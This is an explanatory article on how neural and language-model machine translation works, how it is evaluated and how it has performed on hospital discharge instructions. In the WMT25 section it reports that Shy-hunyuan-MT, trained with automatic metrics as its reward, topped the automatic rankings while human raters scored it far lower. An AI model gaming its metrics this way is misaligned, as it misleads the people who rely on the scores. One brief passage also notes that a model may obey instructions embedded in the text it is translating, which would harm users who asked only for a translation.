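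Each token the system writes becomes part of its next input, which creates a smaller version of the weakness of imitation learning in driving. During training, the decoder usually predicts each token from the human translator's earlier tokens, but in use it has only its own. If it wrongly starts with *Le*, *maison* no longer fits, and the most probable result might be *Le bâtiment bleu*, "the blue building". This is good French, so a reader who can't see the English has no sign of the error.

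The early encoder-decoder systems of 2014 had to squeeze the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and long sentences suffered. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio proposed a remedy that year in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their system kept a vector $h_i$ for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, it gave every source word a score $s_i$ for relevance, turned the scores into weights, and took a weighted average:

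$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)},\qquad c=\sum_i\alpha_i h_i$$

This method is called *attention*. If the scores for "The", "blue" and "house" are 0, 3 and 1 when the decoder is about to write *bleue*, the weights are about 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11. The average $c$ then consists mostly of information about "blue", with some about "house". Attention resembles the IBM method of dividing credit between words, except that the network recalculates the weights for each word of each sentence.

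Those networks still processed a sentence one word after another, which made training slow. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the *transformer*, which uses attention inside the encoder and decoder as well as between them. The network calculates a "query" vector for each token and a "key" vector for each token it might draw on. It scores each pair by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the results, and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Many layers repeat this, each with several sets of weights. Because attention alone ignores word order, the network also receives each token's position.

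In training, a computer can do these calculations for all the tokens of a sentence at once, so developers could use far more text and far larger networks. The computer still writes a translation one token at a time. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer mainly for translation, and nearly all of today's large language models are based on it.

### One network for many languages

According to Yao, Google Translate covers almost 250 languages, which makes more than 60,000 possible pairs if each direction counts separately. Very few of those pairs can have much translated text of their own. The older solution was to translate through English, but the extra step can introduce errors and lose distinctions. French *tu* and *vous* both become "you", and a system translating that "you" into German then has to guess between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*.

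A *multilingual* model instead has one set of parameters, trained on many language pairs together. Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google showed in 2016 that an ordinary neural translator could work this way if developers added a marker for the target language to the source text. A model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could then translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, even though its training data had no examples of that pair.

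Weaver had imagined something similar. He pictured speakers of different languages shouting between tall towers, when they could all go down to a shared basement and talk there. For most of the 1980s, researchers tried to design intermediate representations of meaning by hand. A multilingual network learns its own representations, though people can't easily read them.

A language with little text can benefit from *transfer*. A model that has learned from abundant Spanish text needs fewer examples of Galician, because the two languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar. A language gains less if none of its close relatives has plenty of text. Sharing a model can also make translation worse, because the same parameters have to serve every language. A language pair with plenty of text may do better in a model of its own.

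### Translation by general language models

Developers train a general language model, such as Google's Gemini, to predict the next token in a large and varied body of text. Most of that text has nothing to do with translation, but some comes from bilingual websites, language lessons and novels that explain a foreign phrase in the next sentence. Predicting such text well requires some ability to translate. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports tens of millions of translated pairs in the training data of PaLM, an earlier Google model. Smaller models trained without such material translated substantially worse, though the effect shrank as the models grew. The ability to translate is therefore a by-product of broad training, but it comes partly from translated examples, and developers often add more of these in later training.

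A general language model processes the instructions, the source text and the translation so far as one sequence, so it can use much more context than a system that translates one sentence at a time. For example, in "Apply one patch. Change it every three days," the second sentence becomes *Cámbielo cada tres días* in Spanish because *parche* (patch) is masculine. If the first sentence were about a bandage, *una venda*, the second would begin with *Cámbiela*. A sentence-by-sentence system has to guess the gender, while a general model can use the first sentence to determine it. Weaver had noted that a reader who can see enough words on either side of a word can tell what it means. Language models raise that number, his $N$, to thousands.

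Users can also tell the model who will read the text, which terms to keep and how formal to be. But because instructions and source text arrive in the same sequence, a model may follow a sentence in the document as an instruction instead of translating it. It may also shorten or explain a passage when the user wanted all of it translated.

Researchers have changed their tests to match. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems at the field's main annual evaluation. Research teams submitted 36, and the organisers collected translations from the other 24, which were language models and popular online services. The source texts were whole documents of several paragraphs.

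### What people use now

Google began using Gemini to translate text in Google Translate in December 2025 (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). It started with 20 languages, in the United States and India (Sims, *Google is turning any headphones into real-time translation earbuds*). Yao's anniversary article of April 2026 describes Gemini as part of the service but doesn't break down the 250 languages by type of model. Someone translating into a less widely spoken language may therefore be using quite different technology from someone translating into Spanish. Users can also download languages to translate text without a connection. Those versions have to fit on a phone, so they may translate the same sentence differently from the online service.

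More than a billion people a month ask Google for a translation, and the company translates around a trillion words a month across Translate, Search and its camera and screen tools. That is at most about 1,000 words per person. English to Spanish is the most common pair, and "Thank you" is the most common phrase. These are Google's own counts, and they exclude text that people translate with chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also don't measure how many of the words were dosage instructions, or how many a person checked.

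Speech translation is changing fastest. Older apps first turned speech into text and usually waited for the speaker to finish. Google now uses models that translate audio directly into audio. *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, from June 2026, describes one that translates continuously while the person is talking, in more than 70 languages. Google is now rolling out its successor in Google Translate and the video-calling service Google Meet. The new model starts speaking in under two seconds, down from more than three, according to *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*.

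At 150 words a minute, a speaker says about five words in two seconds. Hindi usually puts the verb at the end of the sentence, with "not" just before it, while English puts both much earlier. A system translating Hindi into English must therefore wait, word the opening so that it fits either meaning, or guess. A text translator can revise a guess before anyone reads it, but listeners hear a spoken guess immediately. Google reports better accuracy along with the shorter delay, based on its own automated tests of 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs.

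Apple introduced live translation through its AirPods in 2025. By Sims's list, it covered nine languages when Google's headphone version appeared that December. Apple's version runs on the phone, whereas Google's sends the speech to its servers, according to MacRumors' *Google Translate iOS App Gets Real-Time Headphone Translation* (2026). The difference matters for private conversations, and people use these tools for more than brief exchanges. Over a third of Google's live sessions last more than five minutes, and Yao mentions job interviews among the uses.

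## How good is machine translation, and which errors remain?

Developers often test translation systems automatically because human judges are slow and expensive, but a translation with the wrong meaning can still score well. Human raters are more reliable, and they judge that the best systems now match or beat commissioned human translations of general text in many language pairs. The remaining errors often occur in fluent sentences, and quality in languages with little written text ranges from excellent to useless.

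### Scoring by shared words

The best-known automatic score is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. It compares a system's output with a *reference*, a translation made by a person, and counts the short sequences of words that the two share. A sequence of $n$ words is an *n-gram*. For each length from one to four, the precision $p_n$ is the fraction of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a *brevity penalty*, which lowers the score when the output's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$:

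$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\times\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing only the few words it was most likely to get right.

Suppose the reference is "do not take this medicine with alcohol" and the system writes "do take this medicine with alcohol". All six words of the output occur in the reference, so $p_1=1$. Of its five two-word sequences, only "do take" is missing from the reference, so $p_2=4/5$. Counting three-word and four-word sequences the same way gives $p_3=3/4$ and $p_4=2/3$. The product of the four precisions is 0.4, and its fourth root is about 0.80. The output has six words and the reference has seven, so the penalty is $e^{1-7/6}\approx0.85$. The score is therefore about 0.67 out of 1, although the instruction now means the opposite.

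"Avoid alcohol while using this medicine" is a good translation, but its BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference translation. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where pooling the counts of matching word sequences makes such zeros rare. Even with pooling, BLEU penalizes a missing "not" no more than a missing "the".

### Learned metrics and human raters

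*Learned metrics* are meant to compare meanings instead of words. COMET, which researchers at the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020, uses a multilingual network to turn the source, the output and the reference into vectors, and a second network to predict a quality score from them. Its developers trained it on translations that people had rated, so it can give a high score to a good translation whose wording differs from the reference. But because COMET also relies on learned patterns, it may barely penalise an error that was rare in the rated translations or that the raters overlooked.

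Learned metrics also disagree with one another. At the WMT25 evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues used five automatic metrics to rank the systems on each paragraph. For about a quarter of the translated paragraphs, the highest and lowest ranks that the metrics gave the same translation differed by at least 60% of the length of the ranking.

Developers can also train a system to do well on the metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small model trained with automatic metrics as its reward, came first in WMT25's automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people later rated. The human raters usually placed it lower. For Egyptian Arabic they gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, which probably explains the low score. At least one of the metrics takes no account of which language the output should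 be in. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) had warned that training on the metrics could inflate automatic scores.

Human evaluation mostly follows one of two methods. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error, label it as minor or major, and assign a category such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula then adds up the penalties; in one widely used version, a minor error counts as one point and a major error as five. In ESA (Error Span Annotation), which is quicker, raters mark minor and major errors without categorizing them. After examining the errors this way, they score the passage from 0 to 100.

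These ratings are noisy too. The WMT25 raters who used ESA spent an average of 23 to 101 seconds on each passage, depending on the language pair. The correlation between raters' scores for the same passages ranged from 0.17 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.23 for Chinese. An average over several hundred ratings is much more dependable than any single one, but it can't remove a bias that the raters share.

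### The claim of human parity

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time. The system's scores didn't differ significantly from those of the human translations, which is how the team defined parity.

Under such a definition, a weak test makes parity easier to claim, because real differences go undetected when raters are careless or see too little text.

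In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk gave translations from the same test to new raters, who were professional translators. These raters had no significant preference for the human version when they judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, but they significantly preferred it when they judged whole articles. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice, for example, that the system has translated a company's name in two different ways.

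Antonio Toral and colleagues found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and closer in structure to the language it came from, so these sentences were easier to translate back into English. On the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts did.

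Microsoft's result therefore applied to isolated sentences, half of them unusually easy, and the judges weren't translators. It was still remarkable for 2018, but much narrower than the word "parity" suggests.

### People against machines at WMT25

The WMT25 organisers avoided most of these weaknesses. They used only texts first written in the source language and showed raters each passage within its document. People rated translations in 16 language pairs, usually from 18 or more machine systems per pair. The English source texts were news, fiction, social media posts and automatic transcripts of online videos. Translation agencies supplied human translations for 15 of the pairs, and the raters scored those alongside the machine translations.

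| Translation | Raters | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | Professionals | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English–Icelandic | Professionals | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | Professionals | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English–Chinese | Professionals | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | Professionals | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | Professionals | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| English–Czech | University team | 84.5 | 88.7 |
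| Czech–German | University team | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | University team | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| English–Ukrainian | Online crowd | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English–Russian | Online crowd | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English–Serbian | Online crowd | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English–Bhojpuri | Online crowd | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Online crowd | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English–Maasai | Online crowd | 9.6 | 9.8 |

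The MQM scores are penalties, so closer to zero is better. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the raters and systems differed.

In nine of the 15 pairs, at least one machine scored significantly higher than the human translation. In five the human translation was alone at the top, and in Korean it tied with two machines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs. General language models had already overtaken older tools. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the leading ones beat DeepL and Google Translate in every pair tested. (Google Translate has since started using Gemini.)

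The table also bears on part of the 2018 dispute, because the results vary with who rated the translations. The human translation came top or tied in five of the six language pairs rated by professional translators or linguists. A machine won in eight of the nine rated by a university team that included researchers and students, or by bilingual speakers recruited online. The languages differ as well, so the raters may not be the reason. But the pattern is what we would expect from Toral and colleagues' finding, which makes the machines' wins less conclusive.

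The comparison also sets one human translation against the best of many machines. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the agencies' translations may not have been revised as carefully as sworn or published ones, and that quality may have varied between agencies. The Russian human translation scored poorly with automatic metrics as well as with the raters. WMT25 therefore shows that the best machines can match an ordinary commissioned translation, which is a lower standard than a professional's best work. However, newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results may understate what machines can do now.

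One researcher checked part of the Serbian evaluation by marking 40 documents again, each in nine versions. The original raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as wrong. Gemini still scored higher than the human translation after the recheck. Only 15 translations had no errors: seven from Gemini, five from Shy-hunyuan-MT and three from human translators.

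The WMT25 findings are subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". A high average can hide failures on difficult cases, so the organisers used a model to predict, from the source text alone, how hard each passage would be to translate. They kept the hardest news, social media and speech documents, then had people rate the half of the resulting test on which the systems' translations differed most.

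Transcribed speech was the hardest kind of text to translate, probably because of speech-recognition errors. In Estonian, the top score was 71 on speech and 97 on fiction. The high fiction scores may be misleading, because the organisers had too little fiction to select hard passages, and raters who look for errors may not penalise a lifeless style. Choosing hard passages makes it easier to tell systems apart, but the scores then don't show how well the systems perform in everyday use.

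### When a good score hides a dangerous error

If a translation says "daily" instead of "twice daily", a rater of general text may count it as one error among several, but it could matter more to a patient than all the others combined. William Mundo led a University of Colorado study of this problem, described in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026). The team had language models translate discharge instructions into Spanish, then compared automatic scores with human review.

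Three of the metrics, BLEU, NIST and ROUGE, count shared words and phrases. The fourth turns each text into a vector and calculates the *cosine similarity* between the vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and texts on the same subject tend to have similar vectors. A general-purpose model may place "mild discomfort" and "severe pain" close together because both are about pain, even though a patient should respond to them very differently.

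The metrics often failed to detect wrong medication instructions, missing advice on when to return to hospital, and mistakes about negation or urgency. Yanjun Gao, one of the researchers, gave the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food", which can still score acceptably because so many words match.

MQM review also often suggested high quality where clinicians disagreed. Replacing software with human reviewers is therefore not enough if the reviewers judge only the language. The clinicians separated errors that could plausibly change what a patient does from awkward style and ambiguous wording.

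Lammert's account gives no error counts, so we can't tell how often a translation with a dangerous mistake scored high. The study also didn't include COMET or other metrics trained on human ratings, which might have done better. But the BLEU example above doesn't depend on any sample, because a metric that counts shared words will always penalise a lost "not" lightly.

### The errors that remain

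The last example in this table comes from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which collects thousands of faulty translations by leading language models. The other examples are invented.

| Error | English source | Meaning of the faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Rest at home. Come back at once if the fever returns. | Rest at home. |
| Lost negation | Do not drive after taking this. | Drive after taking this. |
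| Number or unit | Take two teaspoons. | Take two tablespoons. |
| Ambiguity settled wrongly | Put the drops in the right eye. | Put the drops in the correct eye. |
| Gender by stereotype | The nurse finished his shift. | The (female) nurse finished the shift. |
| Inconsistent terms | The tenant pays the deposit. The tenant keeps a key. | The tenant pays the deposit. The lessee keeps a key. |
| Hallucination | So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs. | So I bought a Sky Q Mini Box on Tmall for upstairs. |

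An *omission* leaves out some of the source's information. Readers of the translation see no gap, because the sentences on either side follow on normally. The omission also barely lowers the BLEU score. If a system leaves a ten-word warning out of a 200-word leaflet and matches the reference everywhere else, it still scores about 0.94.

Small errors in translating units and numbers can greatly change a dose. In Spanish, a teaspoon is a *cucharadita* and a tablespoon is a *cucharada*, so leaving out two letters can triple the dose. Misread punctuation can change it even more. In German, "1.000 mg" means a thousand milligrams, but an English reader would take it to mean one.

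Ambiguity causes trouble when the target language forces a choice that the source leaves to context. "Right" can be *derecho* (the opposite of left) or *correcto* in Spanish, and a system that gives too little weight to "eye" may choose the wrong one. Sometimes the source doesn't specify gender at all. The Turkish pronoun *o* means "he", "she" or "it", so a system translating a sentence about a doctor into English has to guess, and it may favor "he" if its training text contains more male doctors than female ones. The nurse in the table is a clearer failure because the English word "his" indicates a man. If female nurses are much more common in the training text, the system may still produce *la enfermera*. The rest of the Spanish sentence won't reveal the mistake, since *su turno* can mean "his shift" or "her shift".

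Inconsistent terms are harmless in a chat, but in a lease, a reader may reasonably assume that "tenant" and "lessee" are different people. A rater who judges sentences separately will miss this error because each sentence is correct on its own.

Larger models have reduced these problems but not eliminated them. At WMT25, six specialised test collections from research groups showed continuing weaknesses with non-standard input, complex sentences, specialist terms and, in some language pairs, gender.

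### Why translators hallucinate

In translation, a *hallucination* is output with no basis in the source. Older neural translators sometimes produced a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject, or repeated a phrase over and over. Language models often hallucinate differently. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites earlier research in which their hallucinations were mostly text in the wrong language, unwanted extra text and failed attempts to translate. It adds that the extra text can be fluent and depart only slightly from the source.

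Hallucinations can arise because the network predicts each token from both the source text and the translation so far. Normally the source has more influence. When the source provides little guidance, perhaps because it is very short, garbled or in a language the network has hardly learned, the network relies more on what usually comes next in the target language.

Suppose the system is choosing between a faithful next token and an invented one, and each point multiplies a token's probability by $e$. The faithful token gets 3 points from the source and 1 from the text so far, while the invented one gets 0 and 3. The faithful token leads 4 to 3, so it is about 2.7 times as probable. If the source had half as much influence, the invented token would lead 3 to 2.5 and be about 1.6 times as probable. Once the system has written the invented token, it also becomes more likely to continue the invention.

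Researchers can estimate how much each source and target token contributed to an output, although a real network doesn't keep separate tallies for the two. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* describes a method called ALTI+ that looks for hallucinations by finding translations to which the source contributed very little.

Because general language models can do more with a text than translate it, they can also fail to carry out the translation they were asked for. Wu and colleagues call this *instruction detachment*. In one of their examples, a model asked to translate a chat message into Chinese rewrote it in tidier English instead. In another, a model asked for Japanese wrote Chinese. The two languages share many characters, and most wrong-language errors were between similar languages like these.

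### How often it happens

According to Voss's *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (2026), language models hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%. These figures don't describe ordinary translation. They come from the study by Wu and colleagues, some of whom work for Alibaba.

To build HalloMTBench, researchers had four leading models translate about 4 million English texts. Three other language models screened the roughly 16 million translations, and when at least two agreed that a translation contained a hallucination, professional linguists checked it. HalloMTBench contains 5,435 confirmed hallucinations. The researchers then tested 17 models on the source texts of these hallucinations, so every text in the test was one that a leading model had already hallucinated on.

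On these selected texts, the rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to 84% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small model from ByteDance. The usual upper figure of about 60% excludes Seed-X-PPO-7B as an outlier. These rates show that many models fail on the same difficult texts. The ranking calls for some caution because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had two of the three lowest rates, were also two of the three judges.

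The original translations give a better idea of the rate on unselected text. If 5,435 out of 16 million were hallucinations, the rate was about one in 3,000, though the screening may have missed some. Wu and colleagues found that the rate was highest, at about 0.24%, or one in 400, for texts under 50 characters. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts. A dosage label such as "Take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain" has 44 characters. The test texts weren't dosage labels, so the 0.24% may not apply to labels, but labels are also short, which seems to make hallucinations more likely.

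The type of hallucination matters as much as the rate. In the collection, about two thirds of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, which most readers would notice. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 69% were invented additions, like the one about the Chinese shopping site Tmall. A reader without the English text would have no reason to suspect these additions.

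All 11 target languages were well-resourced, yet the collection has 1,025 cases in Portuguese and only 51 in Chinese. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports far higher rates, well above 10% in some translation directions, mainly for low-resource languages and translation out of English. The models it tested are now old and it defined hallucination more narrowly, so its figures can't be compared directly with one in 3,000. A newer collection, *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), may allow better comparisons. Professional translators marked hallucinated words in about 351,000 samples across 38 language pairs.

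### Languages with little text

The choice of system matters far more for *low-resource languages*, which have little translated or digital text for a system to learn from. In WMT25's English–Ukrainian test, every entry that people rated scored between 80 and 90. In Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.6, but Claude 4 scored 47.8 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 10.5. A user who gets good results from a system in Ukrainian can't assume it will be useful in Icelandic.

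Machine translation can be good even in a language with little text to learn from. Gemini scored 94.9 in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, higher than the human translation. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, so a multilingual model can transfer much of what it has learned from Hindi. Shy-hunyuan-MT, however, scored only 1.7 in the same language.

Maasai had the worst results. Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100, and many systems wrote in Swahili, a language from a different family that many Maasai people also speak. Yet the human translation scored only 9.6. Either it was very bad, or the four raters applied a standard that hardly any text could meet, or both. The raters agreed little with one another, so it is difficult to tell. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations into Maasai largely unusable. They are probably right about the machine translations,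 but the scores aren't enough to determine how far those fall short of a competent translator's work.

Automatic metrics don't solve the problem. No one has established that learned metrics are reliable for Maasai or Bhojpuri, so the organisers used chrF++, which mainly counts the short sequences of letters that an output shares with the reference. For Maasai, the raters gave that reference only 9.6, so the automatic ranking rewarded systems for resembling a translation that the raters considered very poor.

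Developers often make test sets for smaller languages by running English tests through a machine translator, one item at a time. *Recovered in Translation* warns that translating without context can introduce inconsistencies and grammatical errors, particularly in lower-resource languages. A correct answer may then be marked wrong because the question was mistranslated. By contrast, a study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* found that the choice of languages in current multilingual datasets tends to make language models look better at low-resource languages than they are.

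Results from well-studied languages are a poor substitute for tests in the language concerned. *HalOmi* retested methods of detecting hallucinations and omissions, using a collection of these errors in 18 translation directions. Conclusions based on a single language pair largely failed to hold for the others.

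## What has happened where hospitals, courts and police relied on machine translation?

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers can machine-translate patients' take-home instructions and ask professionals to look for dangerous errors. The results range from good in Spanish to alarming in Somali. The evidence from policing and the courts consists of individual cases, several of which were discovered only because someone had a reason to check.

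### What goes wrong in discharge instructions

An emergency doctor told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. In hospital English, holding a medicine means not taking it. In Google Translate's Spanish version, the instruction was to keep the medicine, and in its Chinese version, it was to keep taking it. Clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening.

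In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) tested Google Translate on 100 sets of real emergency-department instructions. Bilingual translators translated Google's output back into English, and clinicians compared the result with the original. Of the 647 sentences, 92% were accurate in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. Errors that could cause significant harm affected 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. Among sentences about medication, the figures were 6% and 16%.

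Some of the mistranslations began with mistakes in what the doctors wrote. One typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", which an English reader would understand, but the Chinese translation referred to a spot on the lower back. In both languages, spelling and grammar mistakes multiplied the odds of an inaccurate translation by about 2.6. Testing on carefully edited leaflets would not reveal this problem.

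Google has replaced the software since then, but accuracy still differed widely between languages in later studies. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, asked native speakers of seven languages to rate translations of 20 common phrases. Accuracy ranged from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian, according to figures quoted by Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*.

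Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on 20 standard instructions for children's conditions. In Haitian Creole, reviewers found potentially significant clinical errors at a rate of 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for the professionals, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported. The reviewers preferred the professionals' translations 48.3% of the time in Haitian Creole, 43.3% in Portuguese and 15% in Spanish.

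The differences between tools are harder to establish. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four short instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and professional medical translators rated the results. Copilot and Google Translate each produced three potentially harmful translations out of 12, while ChatGPT-4 produced none. However, a tool that makes a harmful error in one text out of five on average would still make none in 12 texts about 7% of the time.

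### The Seattle comparison

Melissa Martos and colleagues at Seattle Children's Hospital made the most informative comparison of human and machine translation, in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They took 34 discharge instructions that the hospital had issued, most of them built from templates, and divided them into 148 sections. Professional translators scored a human and a machine version of each section without knowing which was which.

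The team counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient. One such error turned a warning to check the position of a child's feeding tube into a warning about a "test tube". In another, a patient would have read about "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of "changes in sensation". One translation of an asthma plan kept the words "I do not feel good" but left out the instruction to take rescue medicine.

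The hospital had chosen a conventional neural translator from Microsoft over a large language model, partly because its informatics leaders feared hallucinations. The study therefore can't show how a language model would have performed. The hospital also tried to improve the translator with its own approved documents: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. In a small preliminary test, only the Vietnamese output improved. Microsoft hadn't enabled customizing the translator for Somali, the language in which it performed worst.

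The professional translations also had many errors. In Chinese, raters found clinically impactful errors in 20% of the sections translated by professionals, compared with 52% of those translated by machine.

### Why sentence accuracy understates the risk to a patient

A patient takes home a whole document, so one wrong sentence about a dose can matter more than 39 correct ones. If each sentence has probability $p$ of being correct, and errors occur independently, the probability that a document of $n$ sentences is entirely correct is

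$$P(\text{no errors})=p^n$$

If each sentence has a 99% chance of being translated correctly, and errors are independent, a 40-sentence leaflet has about a 67% chance of being entirely correct, because $0.99^{40}\approx0.67$. At 90% per sentence, a six-sentence note has about a 53% chance of being entirely correct.

Errors aren't really independent, since a badly written or highly technical document may produce several at once. When the same number of errors fall in fewer documents, more documents have none. The probability that the 40-sentence leaflet has no errors could be anywhere from 60%, if no leaflet had more than one error, to 99%, if every sentence in a faulty leaflet were wrong.

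The formula can be checked against the Seattle study, because the team counted errors both by section and by whole instruction. The last column below applies the formula to the average instruction, which had about 4.35 sections.

| Translation | Sections with a clinically impactful error | Whole instructions with at least one | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, professional | 7% | 12% | 26% |
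| Spanish, machine | 7% | 24% | 26% |
| Vietnamese, professional | 14% | 38% | 47% |
| Vietnamese, machine | 41% | 82% | 90% |
| Chinese, professional | 20% | 59% | 61% |
| Chinese, machine | 52% | 88% | 96% |
| Somali, professional | 13% | 32% | 45% |
| Somali, machine | 92% | 97% | over 99% |

The formula predicts too many faulty documents in every case, as we would expect if errors cluster and documents vary in length. For the machine translations, its prediction is still much closer to the document-level rate than the section-level rate is, except in Somali, where nearly everything was wrong.

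In the Spanish translations, the professionals and the machine each made errors in ten sections, but the professionals' errors fell in four documents and the machine's in eight. With only 34 documents, chance could easily explain that difference. The Spanish result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that patients would be equally safe with either version.

### Newer results in Spanish

Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency-department instructions (*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*). Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but were less accurate in Russian. The researchers put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less, which they considered low. Whether 6% is acceptable depends on what translation, if any, the patient would otherwise have received.

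The best figures come from a hospital in Boston. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) refined their prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then had it translate 100 randomly chosen instructions that doctors had written in their own words. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters reviewed the translations and gave them average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5. They flagged only one, for translating "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, but on review accepted that as a normal Spanish term.

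With no unacceptable translations in 100, the true rate at that hospital could still be as high as 3%. The reviewers also had no human translations to score for comparison. In Seattle, raters found clinically impactful errors in 7% of the sections that professionals had translated into Spanish, so the near-perfect Boston scores may partly reflect more lenient reviewers. Claude may also be better than the Seattle system. To separate these explanations, the same raters would have to score both systems' output alongside human translations.

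Human translations are becoming harder to obtain for comparison with machine output. For *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, researchers at Monash University in Australia commissioned accredited translators to produce reference versions of two invented consultation summaries, then automatically scored six tools by how closely their output resembled these references. The translation company disclosed that its Arabic version began as an AI draft, which a person then reviewed, so a tool could have scored higher in Arabic if its output resembled that of the AI used for the draft. With only two summaries and no clinical review, the study provides little evidence about safety in any case.

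### What patients get without it

For most patients who prefer a language other than English, the alternative to machine translation is instructions in English, rather than a careful professional translation. In UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received written discharge instructions in it. She says professional translations of care plans are available in fewer than 30% of outpatient settings. Khoong argues that researchers should compare the risk of a faulty machine translation with the risk of giving patients instructions they can't read.

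Professional translation usually takes several days, according to the Seattle team, though it can take as little as 90 minutes in exceptional circumstances. The translating itself is a small part of that wait, averaging about 17 minutes in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, by Brewster, Tse and colleagues. A hospital with translators on call could therefore shorten the delay a great deal without any software, though few hospitals could keep a Somali or Armenian translator on call overnight.

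A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $q$ be the share of machine-translated instructions that contain a clinically impactful error, $H_w$ the average harm from one of these, and $H_0$ the average harm from instructions the patient can't read. If correct translations do no harm, machine translation is better than English alone when

$$q\,H_w<H_0$$

In the Seattle study, $q$ was 0.235 for Spanish, so machine translation would be the better choice unless a faulty Spanish document did more than about four times as much harm as an unreadable one. That seems unlikely for most instructions, since a typical faulty document had one bad section and was otherwise usable. For Somali, $q$ was 0.97, so machine translation would be worse if a faulty document did even slightly more harm than an unreadable one. It probably would, since most sections of the Somali documents were wrong.

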